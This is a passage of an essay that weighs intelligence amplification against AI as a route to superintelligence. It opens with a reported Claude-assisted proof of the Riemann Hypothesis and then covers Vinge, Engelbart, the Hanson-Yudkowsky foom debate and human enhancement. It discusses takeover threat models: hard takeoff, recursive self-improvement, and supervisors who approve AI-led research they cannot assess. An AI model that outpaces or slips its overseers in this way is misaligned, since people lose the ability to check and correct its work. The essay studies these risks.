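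On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of his statement. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the two of them toward combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy setting", and had then found the right situation for applying them to the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

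Alpöge gave one example of what Claude contributed. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials, roughly speaking, take the place of whole numbers. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on repeated zeros. You can detect a polynomial's repeated zeros by differentiating it, but nobody can differentiate a whole number in the same way. Claude proposed imitating the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, so a sum up to a trillion would need about a million. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

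The person's part was therefore to choose the direction, and it may have been essential. In an earlier attempt, according to Anthropic, Claude could not resolve the Riemann Hypothesis as asked, but reached another result as a by-product in August 2026. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined that work afterwards. For the November proof, however, Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over months, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The report contrasts this with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

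This is probably the best recent case for Brooks, because an expert and a machine together solved a problem that the machine had not solved when simply asked. However, the models also improved during those months, and nobody has reported giving the November problem to the same model without Alpöge. Alpöge is also a participant describing his own work, and he works for the company. He is candid about where he fell behind, and he describes a collaborator that did the hardest part rather than an instrument that extends a person's own mind.

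#### Who understands it?

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiled and that it proved the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's standard library. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that came with their own proof that they could not accept a false one.

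The proof is correct, but no human has read all of it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge had said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. He later called the figure a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and the real length was about 60,000 pages.

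Mathematicians do understand the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate, which accounts for almost all of the difficulty, and two familiar steps. The estimate sets an upper bound on certain sums over primes, across arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. If the hypothesis were false, the sums would have to exceed that bound somewhere. A symmetry then completes the proof.

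The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has tried to explain that part in ordinary mathematical language. His working guide, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November, reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright, as Rubinstein (2026) notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All thirteen are presumably in the Lean code in a form a computer can check, but a reader of the guide must take them on trust for now. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that extracting the ideas would take years.

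The length of the first version may exaggerate the problem. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the first. Rubinstein ran the checks on it and they all passed. Alpöge had predicted that the argument would shrink. Still, a shorter proof may not be obvious to anybody, and Sernau's team also made a "readable" edition four times as long as the compact one.

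In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through possible chess moves, and adds that the argument appears to rely on existing branches of mathematics. Zador says he is not a mathematician, and the comparison does not fit Alpöge's account of the theta lifts very well. Still, it suggests that a machine might reach the proof without deepening anyone's understanding, a possibility Vinge's example left out.

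Many leading mathematicians had already objected to treating solutions as the goal. In September 2026, two months before the proof, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving them was only a proxy for understanding. In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, Tao had asked his colleagues to give less credit for proving a result first and more for digesting the proof, until the result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

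By that standard Vinge's example has not come true. He imagined a person reaching a proof and understanding it at the same time. In November the proof came before the understanding, and Yates (2026) wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians may look back on it as the moment when AI overtook people in arguably the most difficult kind of mental work. But Vinge had told Marshall that he expected all the routes to the Singularity to run together, and in his 2010 notes he paraphrased the writer David Brin's idea that computers would supply the processing power and people would supply desire and goals. Alpöge supplied the goal for the proof and much of the direction.

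People may yet come to understand this proof, and AI is helping them. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude and two other AI systems to aid his own study. This is the kind of amplification Licklider wanted, applied to a theorem that a machine had already helped to prove.

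## Is amplifying humans a safer route than building AI?

Even if IA is slower than AI at reaching superhuman intelligence, it might be better if it is safer. Near the end of his 1993 discussion of IA, Vinge wrote that he had hoped to find "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity" but had not. He was sure only that the IA proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

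### Vinge's changing answer

Vinge doubted that amplifying humans was safer, partly because an informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He also doubted it because evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, even in a world where the losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. He thought a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon". The Internet route looked more equal, since all mankind would wake up together, but he noted that people could see that as a nightmare too.

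The argument from evolution compares a known flaw in people with the unknown behavior of machines. A machine with no history of fighting could still harm people in pursuit of some other goal, and Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results of the Singularity. Today's AI systems are also not built entirely from scratch, because they learn from human writing, including a great deal about rivalry and war.

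By 2005 Vinge was more concerned with speed. In his notes for that year's conference, he distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman intelligence takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours (Vinge, 2005). He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which might follow an innocent experiment or be the climax of an arms race. IA appealed to him because it might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. He conceded that IA might not slow the transition, but thought it could allow people some thought and control during it.

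Vinge's friend Mike Gannis disagreed, arguing that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" and that machines might be much less destructive. If humans were going to turn themselves into gods, he said, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the objection and suggested two ways to reduce the danger. Nobody could ban secret military research on IA, so he wanted much more public research. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit, because humanity as a whole was already "a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

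Wide access is a good answer to the worry about an elite, but only a partial answer to Gannis. If amplified people keep their old impulses, wider access also means more people can do serious harm. Vinge's answer works if the rest of humanity can restrain those who would do harm, which is easier when everyone's abilities grow slowly and at about the same rate.

In 2010 Vinge noted that many enthusiasts regarded IA as a comforting path because people who became smarter along the way might find the Singularity no harder to navigate than earlier technological revolutions. He did not think extreme IA would be especially safe if it came abruptly, since humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but he thought it could also come gradually. He was more favorable in his later interview with Marshall, where he said that humans had a lot of potential for moral improvement and that the IA and Internet routes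 "look very attractive to me". In his view, their great virtue was that people could guide the transition and make sure that humanlike minds survived it.

Vinge told Marshall that his overall opinion had not changed much over the years, which seems fair, since he never withdrew his 1993 objections. He came to think that gradual change would make them manageable. But he added that most routes could turn out hard or soft, perhaps depending on whether there was a military arms race, which IA by itself does nothing to prevent.

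### Engelbart as a test case

Engelbart's bootstrapping was meant to make the gains from amplification build on one another. Whether amplification stays gradual depends on how strongly they do, so his laboratory became a test case in a later argument about AI. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts mostly from late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind.

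Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It picks tools that are useful for improving one another, spends millions on improving them, and keeps the results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought Engelbart had come closer to it than anyone else he knew. Engelbart had seen very early that computer tools could improve one another, knew in some detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Hanson also credited Engelbart with never suggesting that the team might take over the world.

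Engelbart's team did not come close to displacing anyone. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea, and doubted that a look at modern software would have made much difference. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do better if that need was enough to stop Engelbart.

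Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools could not improve the most important part of thinking. Engelbart had written enthusiastically, and accurately, about how much easier it would be to cut and paste text than to retype it. But if he overestimated tenfold the share of a writer's work spent struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20 per cent would actually be 2 per cent. The rest of the work is finding good sentences and arguments, which the brain does through processes that people cannot observe in themselves and that a text editor does not change.

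The same limit applies when people use the tools to design better tools. Yudkowsky imagined a 50 per cent boost in productivity that leads to a further 10 per cent, which leads to a further 1 per cent. Together these gains multiply productivity by about 1.67 (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01), and growth more or less stops there. Each gain is a fifth or a tenth of the one before, but runaway growth would require each to set off another at least as large. He also supposed that the outside world had a thousand times as many brains as the team. Even working at the old rate, it would still do about 600 times as much work as the team.

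A small team also depends on other people's progress. Engelbart had to get his hardware and electricity from outside, and could not use his own methods to improve either. If a team creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky thought this was too small to notice.

Yudkowsky made these numbers up to illustrate the argument, and the true share of mechanical work may be much larger in some fields. Licklider recorded it as 85 per cent of his own work. But even if a machine had done all of it, his output would have risen by a large amount only once.

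One objection is that Engelbart's idea succeeded outside his laboratory. Engineers need computers that run on earlier chips to lay out a modern chip with billions of transistors. Programmers use software to write software, and the Internet lets them share what they learn. On this view, the compounding tool was the whole computing industry. Yudkowsky accepted much of this, remarking that "computer mice did take over the world", but he described the process as a broad, slow cascade that became part of ordinary economic growth. In 2008 he still did not think computers had improved people's thinking as much as the Scientific Revolution had.

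The broad, slow cascade made Engelbart's route disappointing as a plan for rapid progress, but it also made the route fairly safe. Such a cascade is close to what Vinge wanted from a soft takeoff, in which many people take part, rivals can copy one another's advances, and no single group pulls far ahead.

Yudkowsky saw one way past the limit. It "would be a different story" if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual work that people elsewhere were doing.

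### When the tool does the research

Engelbart's problem also limits an AI that only speeds up routine work. Suppose programmers spend a tenth of their time typing code and the rest deciding what to build and checking that it works. If an AI does all the typing, they can finish at most about 11 per cent more software in the same time.

An AI that leads research is closer to Yudkowsky's "different story". Suppose an AI leads a quarter of a laboratory's work on building better AI, while people supervise. If people did the other three quarters, and could do no more than before, the total would be 1/0.75, or about 1.33 times what they would have done alone, which is not yet a runaway. If the AI's share were 90 per cent, the total would be 10 times as much, and at 99 per cent it would be 100 times. Unlike Licklider's output, the total has no fixed ceiling, because the AI's share can keep growing.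 The calculation treats all the work as equally valuable and ignores other limits, such as the supply of computers for experiments, but it shows why the change from helping with research to leading it matters so much.

Engelbart would have had grounds to still call this amplification. He wanted to improve the whole system of people, tools and methods, and he was happy to let the computer take the lead for a while. By that measure, a laboratory that gets more done with an AI has been amplified. This fits Licklider's division of labour less well, because he expected people to form the hypotheses as well as set the goals and judge the results.

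Vinge's argument for safety gives a stricter test. He valued IA because it would let researchers keep up, so the arrangement keeps that advantage only if the supervisors understand the work well enough to notice when it is going wrong. If they mostly approve results they could not have assessed themselves, it has become the AI route, even though people are still involved. The AI's share of the work would not show whether this has happened, because it measures who leads the work, not how well anyone understands it.

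### From better tools to better brains

Yudkowsky also doubted Engelbart's approach for another reason. He wrote in the debate that no software could turn an average user into an Engelbart, and that to do so "you would very probably have to reach into the brain". He had already considered that option in a chapter on AI drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The chapter (Yudkowsky 2006) cites Vinge's 1993 essay for the point that a future with smarter-than-human minds is different in kind, but it cites nothing by Engelbart.

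Yudkowsky disagreed with Vinge about which route to take. He compared amplifying a brain to enlarging a bird or grafting jet engines onto it, and expected that building a Boeing 747 from scratch would be easier. That a bird already flies, as a brain already thinks, does not help an engineer who wants a much bigger bird but doesn't understand flight. In the extreme case, someone would scan a brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and then upgrade it. Anyone able to do that would have more computing power than a brain and very detailed pictures of how its circuits work, and Yudkowsky thought somebody would almost certainly have used those advantages to build an AI first.

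Yudkowsky did not think enhanced people were safe by default either. The brain did not evolve to be modified, and the further an enhancement took it from its natural state, the greater the risk of insanity. An augmented person who turned out badly might be clever enough to build a dangerous AI. He granted that a kind person starts out with all the moral complexity that a programmer would have to put into a machine, and he was not very confident that AI was the safer or easier route. His main worry was that people would neglect AI safety in the hope that augmented humans would solve the problem, which could be fatal if AI came first.

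In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, also doubted that amplifying humans would help with Friendly AI. This was Yudkowsky's term for AI whose goals are reliably good for people. Muehlhauser thought that any powerful way to make people smarter would spread widely and speed up science in general, including research on dangerous AI. He thought it would be very hard to restrict to safety researchers, unless it had a drawback, such as a 10 per cent chance of cancer, that only the most dedicated would accept. He also suspected that safety research lacked good philosophical judgement more than high IQs, and he was not convinced that a high IQ reliably brought good judgement.

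Muehlhauser used Vinge's term, intelligence amplification (IA), without mentioning Vinge or Engelbart, and by then its meaning had changed. His example was cognitive genomics, the study of genes that affect intelligence. Vinge had listed biology as a separate route in 1993, and still did when he spoke to Marshall. Arguments about one route don't carry over to the other. A genetic change might reach the hidden part of thinking that Engelbart's tools left alone. But Vinge liked IA partly because thousands of researchers were already working on it and many people could benefit as it developed, and neither was true of changing people's genes.

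In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom again considered the routes together, discussing biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces and networks alongside AI as paths to superintelligence. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a university seminar's diagram of the debate that follows the book, presents cognitive enhancement as both a danger, because it is itself a path to superintelligence, and a precaution, because it could prepare people for superintelligent machines.

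By 2025 Yudkowsky had come to support enhancement, but only if the world stopped developing advanced AI first, a position he shared with Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the book's website, they wrote that trying to keep up was "doomed", but that humanity should augment people anyway because smarter people might find a way out. They also saw a risk in brain research, since a partial understanding of how brains store information might give AI researchers ideas before the biologists finished.

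Some advocates of enhancing humans hoped for better judgement as much as greater brilliance. *Why would making humans smarter help?* described people who still make plenty of mistakes but are no longer systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields. It argued that enhancement deserved far more investment, though it was very uncertain whether enhancement would work. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) expected human intelligence amplification to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI. He works on amplification himself, and he asked for counterarguments that might talk him out of it.

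### Should people come first?

The best reason to start with people is that they already care about people. Nobody has to teach 

an enhanced child affection for its family or a dislike of cruelty from scratch, whereas AI developers have to train in the equivalent with imperfect methods. This advantage is greatest for modest enhancement, because somebody a little cleverer than the cleverest person alive is still a familiar kind of creature. Vinge doubted that a mind would stay familiar once it had grown far beyond its beginnings. In 1993 he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

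The other attraction of amplifying humans is that change would be slower. Children take two decades to grow up, so parents, schools and governments would have time to see how the first enhanced generation turns out. But smarter people would also be better at building AI. Suppose safe AI needs 60 more years of research and unsafe AI needs 40. If enhancement doubles the speed of all research, those times fall to 30 and 20 years. Unsafe AI still arrives first, and people have half as long to prepare for it. For safe AI to arrive first, safety research would have to go more than three times as fast while other AI research went only twice as fast.

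Enhancing human intelligence might improve AI safety more than AI capabilities, because safety depends more on foresight. Developers can improve an AI's abilities by trial and error and by buying more computers, but they may not get a second attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Muehlhauser had considered a related argument, that IA would make designers' understanding more important in AI development, but doubted that the effect was large enough to matter. The larger hope is that smarter people would decide not to build unsafe AI, which depends on their wisdom and incentives as well as their intelligence.

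Unequal access to enhancement could produce Vinge's "sinister elite." Rich families would probably get genetic enhancement first, and an advantage that begins before birth is hard for others to make up. Access to AI is also unequal. More than a billion people use it, but a few companies build the strongest systems and decide who may use them. A government could offer enhancement through public hospitals, as Vinge's argument for wide access would suggest, but forcing people to accept it would create a different problem.

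The hardest objection to putting people first is that AI is already so far ahead. The proposed halt to AI is meant to address this. In the example above, it would stop the 40-year clock while enhanced people worked through the 60 years of safety research. Vinge did not believe such a halt was possible. He thought a legal ban would only ensure that somebody else got the technology first, and he told Marshall that nothing short of nuclear war or a similar catastrophe could stop or slow the progress. The halt would also have to be long unless someone finds a way to enhance adults, because a child conceived with enhanced genes in 2027 would not be ready to start research until about 2050.
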